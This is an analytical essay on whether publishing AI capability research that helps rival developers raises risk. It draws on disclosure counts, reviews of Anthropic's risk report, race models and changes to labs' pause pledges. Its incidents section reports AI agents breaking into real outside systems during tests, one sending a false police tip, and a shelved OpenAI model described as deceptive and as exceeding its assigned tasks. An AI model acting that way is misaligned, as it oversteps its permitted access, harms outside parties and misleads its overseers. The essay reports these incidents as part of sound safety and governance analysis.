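SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, counted safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. Reuters reported the findings in October, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them.

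Safety results matter most when they are published at launch, because users can still decide not to adopt the model and governments can still object. These nine companies almost never published results that early. But the count treats all 857 models alike, and many were presumably small variants that a developer might not test separately, since nine companies could hardly have produced that many major models. The count also goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published safety evaluations.

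Companies may also have tested privately. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes regular testing by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute that works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. In July 2025, CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Chinese models therefore undergo more testing than a count of company disclosures suggests. CAICT's tests have found high safety and security risks, but it has anonymised most of the results, so a foreign team cannot link most of those risks to a particular developer.

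When few developers in a country publish safety results, one developer's silence is weak evidence that it is careless. In the earlier example, lacking a framework cut the chance that a developer was careful from 50% to 20%, because only 5% of careful developers lacked one. If 60% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones in a country publish no safety results, silence cuts the chance only from 50% to 43%.

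The index's reviewers attribute the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation. Safety work required by law isn't caution in the sense used here, but it reduces the direct harm from uplift just as well, as long as the company can't easily evade the law.

### Incidents at the leading companies

Several serious incidents at the leading companies became public only after the index's reviewers had finished. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

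Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

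Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). So the four companies with the highest scores in the index all had models that broke into other organizations' systems.

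These incidents are evidence that high scorers' precautions can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that high scorers are less careful than other developers. An incident of this kind requires an agent capable of breaking in, and it becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it. Suppose a leader and a follower each have ten such incidents in a year. If the leader looks harder, and so detects and publishes eight while the follower detects and publishes one, the leader will seem eight times as dangerous.

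How a company handles an incident is therefore more informative than the number it reports. A team can check who discovered the problem, how long the company took to tell those affected, and whether it gave anything up in response. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow to tell those affected. Anthropic, to its credit, did give something up. As it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions on real websites. This makes the tests less realistic. But Anthropic was also slow. In one of those cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

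### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the highest-scoring company's account of its own risks, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if something went wrong.

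Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

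METR's review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. That veto power makes the review's unfavourable conclusion fairly credible, and letting METR publish it counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour.

In November, METR published two further assessments, based on much greater access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

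Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that it had cut confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. Concern about spillovers can therefore make caution harder to verify. Anthropic may well be sincere, since details of how a leading developer speeds up its research would be useful to rivals. But a careless company could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference.

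In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can be one at all. Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that its own disclosures mention strong social ties between the two groups. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. These objections give more reason to doubt METR's favourable findings than its criticism of Anthropic's safety case, which friendship with the company's staff would be unlikely to explain.

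The October verdict is the most important of these findings for a team weighing spillovers. If limited capabilities kept the risk low, Anthropic's good record so far doesn't show that its precautions would work on a stronger model, and uplift from spillovers would remove some of the protection those limits provided.

### Weighing caution against capability

A careful developer at the frontier may create more risk than a careless one well behind it. How far behind the careless developer must be for this to hold depends on how fast danger grows with capability and how much of that danger each developer's precautions prevent.

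A developer's remaining share is the share of potential harm that gets past its precautions. Suppose this is 20% for a careful developer and 80% for a careless one, and the potential harm from a model doubles with every four months of progress. If an unprotected model at the frontier would do 100 units of harm, the two developers compare as follows.

| How far behind the careless developer is | Harm from the careful developer, at the frontier | Harm from the careless developer |
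|---|---|---|
| Level | 20 | 80 |
| 4 months | 20 | 40 |
| 8 months | 20 | 20 |
| 12 months | 20 | 10 |

The two are equally dangerous when the careless developer is eight months behind. In general:

break-even distance = doubling time × log₂(careless developer's remaining share ÷ careful developer's remaining share)

The same figures give each developer's weight. When harm doubles every four months, one extra month raises it by about 19%. A month therefore adds 3.8 units of harm for the careful developer at the frontier and 1.9 for a careless one a year behind, so helping the careful developer would do twice as much direct harm.

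But many followers are closer than that. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months between the best closed and open-weight models. At that distance, the careless developer in this example is still twice as dangerous as the careful one. If harm took a year to double, the break-even distance would be two years, and caution would matter more than capability in almost any realistic comparison.

Real dangers also grow less smoothly. A model may need to pass some threshold before it can help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control, and a careless developer whose models are below that threshold creates none of that particular risk. Its models may cross the threshold later, but by then other people may have had time to prepare.

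The example also shows why it isn't enough for a developer to be more careful than its rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate, and argues that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Ranking developers by caution helps a team judge whose uplift is worse, given equal capability, but it doesn't show that anyone's uplift is safe.

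### A rating that gives ranges

A team can estimate each developer's remaining share as a range and narrow it as evidence comes in. The point values below are rough choices, and a team should change them if it has better grounds.

1. Start every developer at 10–100%.
2. Lower the top of the range by 20 points for each strong sign of caution in the past year: a costly delay or refusal, good results in tests the developer didn't control, or access for outsiders who were free to publish. Take off half as much if the company could edit the findings or probably had other motives.
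3. Lower the top by another 10 points if the developer publishes both a safety framework and test results for its main models.
4. Raise the bottom by 10 points for each sign of carelessness: a serious incident that the company reported late or could easily have prevented, a safety promise it dropped, poor results in outside tests, or silence where similar companies publish.
5. If the two ends cross, the evidence conflicts, so swap them and look for more.
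6. Adjust for capability, and repeat the exercise every six months.

Here is the method applied to three invented developers.

| Developer | Evidence of caution | Evidence of carelessness | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leader | Refused a large contract (20), outside access with redactions (10), framework and tests (10) | Incident reported late (10), weakened pledge (10) | 30–60% |
| Quiet follower | None | None, in a country where few publish | 10–100% |
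| Careless follower | None | Poor outside results (10), dropped promise (10), silent while its peers publish (10) | 40–100% |

Suppose both followers are eight months behind the rival leader. If potential harm doubles every four months, the followers' ranges shrink to a quarter, which is 3–25 for the quiet follower and 10–25 for the careless one. The rival leader's range is 30–60, so a month of uplift to the leader is worse than a month to either follower, even if the team has misjudged the followers' caution as badly as the ranges allow. If potential harm doubles only once a year, the followers' ranges become 6–63 and 25–63. All three ranges then overlap, so the team has no good reason to weight any of the developers more heavily.

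The team should calculate the net harm of publishing at both ends of the range estimated for each developer's caution. If the decision is the same at both ends, the team doesn't need to know more about that developer's caution. If the decision changes, the team can look for the missing evidence that would narrow the range most, such as an outside test of the developer's latest model.

The team should also rate its own company, using only what an outsider could see. If that rating seems unfairly harsh because it leaves out careful work done in private, the team's ratings of rivals may be unfairly harsh for the same reason.

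## How a narrower lead changes risk in race models

The caution ratings help assess the direct effect of uplift. The effect of a narrower lead depends on how the leader reacts, and most of the reasoning about this reaction comes from mathematical models of races. These models disagree on whether helping a follower makes a race more dangerous, mostly because they assume different sources of danger.

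### A leader that gives up safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

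A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0.8, the team gets 0.2 when a rival succeeds, which makes that outcome 80% as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. The second team compares two values:

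overtaking = s − Δ (at most)

letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which rearranges to:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, because more safety is better for it as long as it still wins. With e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.4, that level is 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.1. Winning would then be worth 0.1 to it, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.2). If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake.

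The table shows what happens if a publication adds 0.1 to somebody's capability.

| Who gains 0.1 | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The follower | 0.3 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| The leader | 0.5 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

This supports keeping capability gains from followers, but it gives no reason to treat careless followers differently from careful ones. The second team never builds anything, so it doesn't matter how carefully it would have built. A careful follower with the same capability and enmity adds as much risk as a careless one, because the risk comes from how close the follower is to the leader.

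A follower's attitude can matter only through enmity, e, which is low for a team that dreads disaster much more than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but if teams differed, the follower's e would limit the leader's safety, because the follower decides whether to overtake. Lower enmity makes the race safer overall, but it also makes the leader's safety more sensitive to the size of the lead. At e = 0.5, giving the follower 0.1 more capability lowers the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.6, a bigger drop than the same change would cause at e = 0.8.

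Once the lead reaches e, the leader is completely safe, and a larger lead doesn't reduce risk further. If e is 0.8, a leader that is 0.9 ahead could let its follower catch up by 0.1 without changing the risk.

The last row of the table is harmless because only the gap between the teams matters. The model leaves out calendar time, so the equal-weight worry about lost time can't arise in it. Using the result in the sum for net harm requires converting capability into months. If complete safety would delay a developer by ten months compared with no precautions, one month corresponds to 0.1 of capability. At e = 0.8, each month of lead lost then raises the chance of disaster by 12.5 percentage points, and a paper that helps the nearest rival catch up by half a month raises it by about 6. So large an effect from a single paper is hard to believe, and the model probably exaggerates it by assuming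 that the slightest advantage decides the race.

Reducing enmity can do more than protecting the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If they all pledge half, and regard money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a leader that is 0.4 ahead raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If a spillover then moved the follower forward by 0.1, cutting the lead to 0.3, the leader's safety would be 0.6, still higher than before the pledge.

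### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

When two teams in this race are level, Δ is zero, so neither takes any precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get a very different answer by letting luck affect who wins. They add a measure of how decisive the race is. When it is zero, each side is equally likely to win whatever it does, and as it rises, the more capable side becomes more likely to win.

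In a simplified version, two evenly matched teams, each with e = 0.8, are both completely safe, and one considers giving up one percentage point of safety. It would have won half the time anyway, so it loses 0.005 on average by making the cut. Each extra victory is worth about 0.8 more than a defeat, so the cut is worthwhile only if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If it raises the chance by less, both teams stay completely safe even though they know they are evenly matched. If it raises the chance by 1.25 points, they settle at a safety level of 0.5.

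In the original model, the same tiny cut would turn an even chance of winning into a certainty. Real AI development is far less predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that top AI developers have published capabilities results while still investing significantly in safety. Losing a month of lead probably does little harm while the path to advanced AI is uncertain, and more once everybody can see what remains to be done.

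Publication also shows rivals how far its authors have got. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this kind of knowledge can add to the danger. In their formulas, with two teams, e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is:

- 0% if no team knows any capabilities, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows them all

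A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. If it also knows its rivals' capabilities, it takes risks when one of them is close, and winners have a close rival more often than they are weak.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous case only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, it is safer for capabilities to be public than private, because a team that overestimates its rival may cut corners needlessly. A paper that reveals its authors' progress could therefore reduce risk at an early stage, even if its method narrows their lead, so they would have to weigh the two effects.

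Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing side's precautions affect the risk of disaster. A weaker team then becomes more careful, because its choices matter even if it loses. But each side also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to leave them to the other. This second effect is stronger, so the risk rises as more of it depends on the loser.

### A follower that gambles

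In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader cuts its own safety just enough that the second team has no reason to take a reckless gamble. If the leader can't prevent that gamble, helping the second team may reduce risk.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When two states are highly hostile to each other and the laggard is fairly close in capability, the laggard is willing to cut corners to get ahead. In that case, the risk to both states falls if the laggard catches up.

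The values from the earlier race roughly show why. Suppose a follower that rushes out an unsafe system has an even chance of victory or disaster, for an expected value of 0.5.

| Follower | Value of waiting | Value of rushing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hostile (e = 0.8), close behind a careful leader | 0.2 | 0.5 | Rushes |
| Very hostile, level, with an even chance in a careful race | 0.6 | 0.5 | Waits |
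| Less hostile (e = 0.4), close behind a careful leader | 0.6 | 0.5 | Waits |

A very hostile follower has little to lose by rushing while it is behind, but once it is level, it has a good chance of winning without rushing. A less hostile follower doesn't rush even when it is behind, so catching up can't make it safer. A very weak follower may not rush either, however hostile it is, because waiting would still be better if rushing gave it only a 10% chance of success. Stafford and colleagues find that a moderately hostile or weak follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so uplift adds to the danger.

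Helping the states that a team would least like to help might, in theory, make everybody safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for the psychology behind this, reporting that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. But the benefit comes from catching up, which one paper is unlikely to achieve. Half a month of uplift would leave a follower that is four months behind still three and a half months behind. It could also bring a weak and hostile follower close enough to the leader for a gamble to look worthwhile, so a team can't count on its paper making a rival more cautious.

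In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which a leader deliberately shares some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The deal can enforce itself because each side loses something by breaking it, but when the prize for being ahead is large, it works only for some sizes of gap. If the leader publishes a discovery openly, the laggard gets the same help without conditions, and the leader can no longer offer that discovery in exchange for restraint.

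### When only the most capable AI is dangerous

Slowing down is another way for a leader to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing things like alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. The less capable firm adds nothing to the danger.

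A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways the firms could behave:

- **Racing.** Both firms always go at full speed.
- **Pacing.** A follower races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or pause to let it. Once they are level, they keep to the safety threshold, or pause until safety catches up with them. If they are too far above the threshold, they race after all, because the wait would cost too much.

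Whether racing or pacing can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of danger that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the real, changing rate. Only racing can last if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing can if it is above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, both are possible, and firms that expect each other to race will race even though they would both earn more by pacing. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both patterns are possible.

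Uplift to the follower doesn't immediately change the danger here as long as the follower stays behind, because the most capable AI is no more capable than before. But it does change the leader's incentives. A leader that slows down gradually loses the extra profit from being ahead, and is rewarded only once the follower catches up and slows down too. That happens sooner if the follower is closer.

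The paper's example makes it possible to work out when slowing is worthwhile. It uses a discount rate of 3. For a leader exactly on the safety threshold, with values in units of its current profit rate:

value of slowing down = 0.333 + 0.067 × e^(−6 × gap)

value of racing forever = 0.345

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity.

| Gap between the firms | Value of slowing down | Value of racing forever | What the leader does |
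|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Slows down |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Slows down |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Races |

The break-even gap is about 0.29. A leader that is 0.4 ahead will race forever, with growing danger, but if a publication gives the follower 0.2, the leader slows to the pace of safety and the danger never arises. If the leader gets the 0.2 instead, its AI jumps above the threshold and is immediately dangerous, and the wider gap gives the leader more reason to keep racing. Uplift to both firms is also harmful, because it makes the most capable AI more capable without narrowing the gap. These results conflict with those of *Racing to the Precipice*, where uplift to the leader helped, uplift to the follower hurt and uplift to both made no difference.

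The benefit depends on the follower slowing down once it draws level. In the same example, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is 0.1 ahead and expects its rival to keep racing after catching up. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, less than the 0.345 it gets from racing. Here, something like the follower's caution affects the leader's decision. Uplift to a rival can bring about a slowdown if that rival would join it. If the rival would keep racing, the uplift has no benefit, and it does harm if it puts the rival ahead of the leader.

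The model is less useful for judging the direct effect. In it, both firms share one safety threshold, so a careless firm is no more dangerous than a careful one with the same capability, and neither is dangerous while it is behind. Anyone worried about followers with weak safeguards will want to include that danger, as Gan does by treating the follower's most capable AI as a separate source of catastrophe.

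The result depends on how firms make money. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which a stronger rival gives the leader more reason to keep going. The danger again comes only from the most capable firm, but a firm that stops can never resume. In the paper's main example, the firms share a prize according to how advanced they are.

Suppose a month of progress raises the leader's profit by 10% multiplied by its rival's share of the market. Another month is worth 1% to the leader if the rival has stopped with a 10% share, because there is little left to win, and 4% if the rival has stopped with 40%. If each month also carries a 2% chance of disaster, the leader stops in the first case and continues in the second. Uplift to the follower therefore makes the leader go further.

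*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses a profit formula in which a given amount of progress raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however strong its rival is, so a stronger rival adds no pressure to race. I don't expect that to hold for companies selling similar AI models to the same customers, so I would discount the favourable result for follower uplift somewhat.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder in both papers. In the September model, a firm that speeds up privately can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out, so agreements to pace development work in more kinds of race when firms reveal what their undeployed models can do. But in *Racing to Ruin*, when firms doubt each other's rationality, quicker detection can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop, and only very quick detection removes that temptation. A team could tell rivals how capable its models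 are without sharing how it built them, which would give them much less uplift than sharing both.

### More competitors, or complete sharing

Publication can also bring new developers into the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from the same range, the leader's average lead over the second team is the width of that range divided by one more than the number of teams. The average lead therefore falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. If the width of the range equals the teams' enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

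Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the size of the lead. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to leave it worse off. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

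The critical number of firms also determines what happens when every firm gets more resources, which is roughly what a published method for cheaper training provides. The extra resources always make AI arrive sooner. With few firms, each can invest more in both safety and speed, so the technology may be safer when it arrives, but with many firms, the extra resources make it more dangerous. A paper describing such a method could therefore lower the risk in a race between three companies and raise it in a race between twenty, particularly if cheaper training is what allowed the other seventeen to enter.

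More competitors and smaller gaps between them need not speed up a race if developers share everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact figures.

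Gan then supposes that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. In that case, the labs slow to the coordinated pace without any rule requiring it. No lab can get ahead, so none gains a commercial advantage from speed. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each has to account for the full danger its research creates.

Gan's result seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that level teams take no precautions. The results differ because a level team in *Racing to the Precipice* can still win by taking slightly fewer precautions than its rival, whereas Gan's labs can't keep any advantage they gain. Publishing one paper is much more like narrowing a lead than like complete sharing, because it brings developers closer together but still leaves them able to win with their next private discovery. Gan adds that real releases come late, omit some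 research and also reach foreign rivals.

### Choosing a sign for the sum

None of these models has a track record of predicting what AI companies do, so a team has to choose between them by which assumptions fit its own case. For most single papers, I think the best starting point is to assume that narrowing the lead does a small amount of harm. This requires only that the leader is giving up some speed for safety and would give up less if a rival were closer behind. The arguments that helping a follower makes the race safer require more. Either the follower must be hostile enough to gamble and the help must bring it level with the leader, or the leader must trust the follower to slow down once it catches up.

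That starting point should be well below the 12.5 percentage points a month from the earlier example, because luck and uncertainty make small leads less decisive. Even a negative figure is defensible if the leader has publicly offered to slow down when a particular rival does, and that rival has shown that it would.

| Model | Main assumptions | Effect on risk of uplift to the follower | Effect on risk of uplift to the leader |
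|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known | The highest score always wins; only the winner's safety matters | Higher, unless the lead stays above e | Lower, until the lead reaches e |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck affects who wins; the loser's safety may matter too | Probably small, and higher in a decisive race | Probably small, and lower in a decisive race |
| Stafford and colleagues | A laggard can deploy a risky technology to get ahead | Lower if a capable, very hostile laggard catches up; otherwise higher | May leave a hostile laggard with more reason to gamble |
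| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Only the most capable AI is dangerous; firms can pause and resume | Lower if it persuades the leader to slow down; none if both race; higher if the follower overtakes | Higher once its AI is above the safety threshold |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Only the most capable AI is dangerous; stopping is permanent | Higher if a stronger rival makes progress more profitable | The leader stops at the same level, but gets there sooner |
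| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms split scarce resources between speed and safety | Higher if it adds a competitor | Not treated separately; more resources for every firm help only if firms are few |
| Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard* | Labs compete for a prize and share the danger | Lower only if all labs share all findings at once | The same, since complete sharing leaves no leader |

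## Whether leaders grow less careful as rivals close in

Most of the race models assume that a leader gives up some safety when a rival gets closer. If real companies don't behave this way, the sum's value for harm per month of lead lost is close to zero, and a team can concentrate on what each recipient will do with its uplift.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from a leader that lost ground for a reason unrelated to its own safety work, such as a rival's surprise release. If the leader cut its testing soon afterwards and restored it once its lead recovered, the change in its lead would be the likely cause. Companies rarely disclose how long they test a model or why they stop, so outsiders rely on published policies, delayed releases and public statements. A change in any of these can have several causes.

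| Possible cause of a change in caution | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| A shrinking lead | The change follows a rival's advance, and affects companies that had a lead to lose |
| Commercial pressure | The change comes before a product launch or share sale, whatever the lead |
| Politics | Companies with different positions in the race change together when the government's attitude shifts |
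| Technical problems | The change affects safeguards that proved unworkable, or tests that gave unclear results |

Companies that weaken a promise also have a reason to blame careless rivals, since that sounds more responsible than admitting they want the revenue.

### Pause pledges and the clauses about competitors

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed the most openly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective that May, the company repeated its promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

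The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, covers three situations. It calls models "highly capable" if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong safety case, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
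| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, much as the race models assume. Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most worrying case in those models. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, a point it clarified in April.

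Anthropic says it changed its rules because, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company was responding to a problem it expected, so the change doesn't show that it had already reacted to a shrinking lead.

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave a broader explanation:

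- **Technical:** its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them didn't prove that the models were dangerous.
- **Political:** the climate had turned against regulation, and governments had acted slowly.
- **Practical:** one company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet alone. Anthropic's example was a level of security against top state hackers that RAND considered "currently not possible".

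Anthropic couldn't meet that security standard even if it had no rivals, so competition explains only part of the change. Press accounts emphasized competition more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

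Anthropic weakened a promise about future models, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, emphasises that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. GovAI's initial reaction to the update was still rather negative.

The other three companies had put conditions of this kind in their frameworks a year earlier. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that safeguards do much less good if only some developers use them. The same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company couldn't reduce the risk. A model may not meet that description if a competitor's model already makes the attack possible. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust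 its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to make any adjustment public.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the four companies' weakened or dropped pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

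These changes are good evidence that companies don't want to be the only one bound by a strict rule, but weaker evidence that a shrinking lead makes them less careful. Meta made a similar change even though it was behind the other three and had no lead to protect. All four companies also faced the same political climate, which could explain why their changes were similar. They may also have copied one another, since Anthropic had more to lose by keeping a stricter promise once its rivals had made theirs conditional.

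### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four unnamed services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

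OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework led the company to slow down even though reviewers had just called its pause pledge weakened.

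According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was insisting at about the same time that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. The two leading companies were competing closely and made opposite decisions, so how close they were can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI had just had a serious incident and a worrying test result, whereas Anthropic's incidents were less severe by Amodei's account.

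OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The decision was announced on August 7, so any resulting delay was less than four weeks.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

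This is real restraint in a close race, but OpenAI probably gave up less than the headlines suggest. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company still had a leading product. It released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Customers also dislike an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so the model it held back was partly a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

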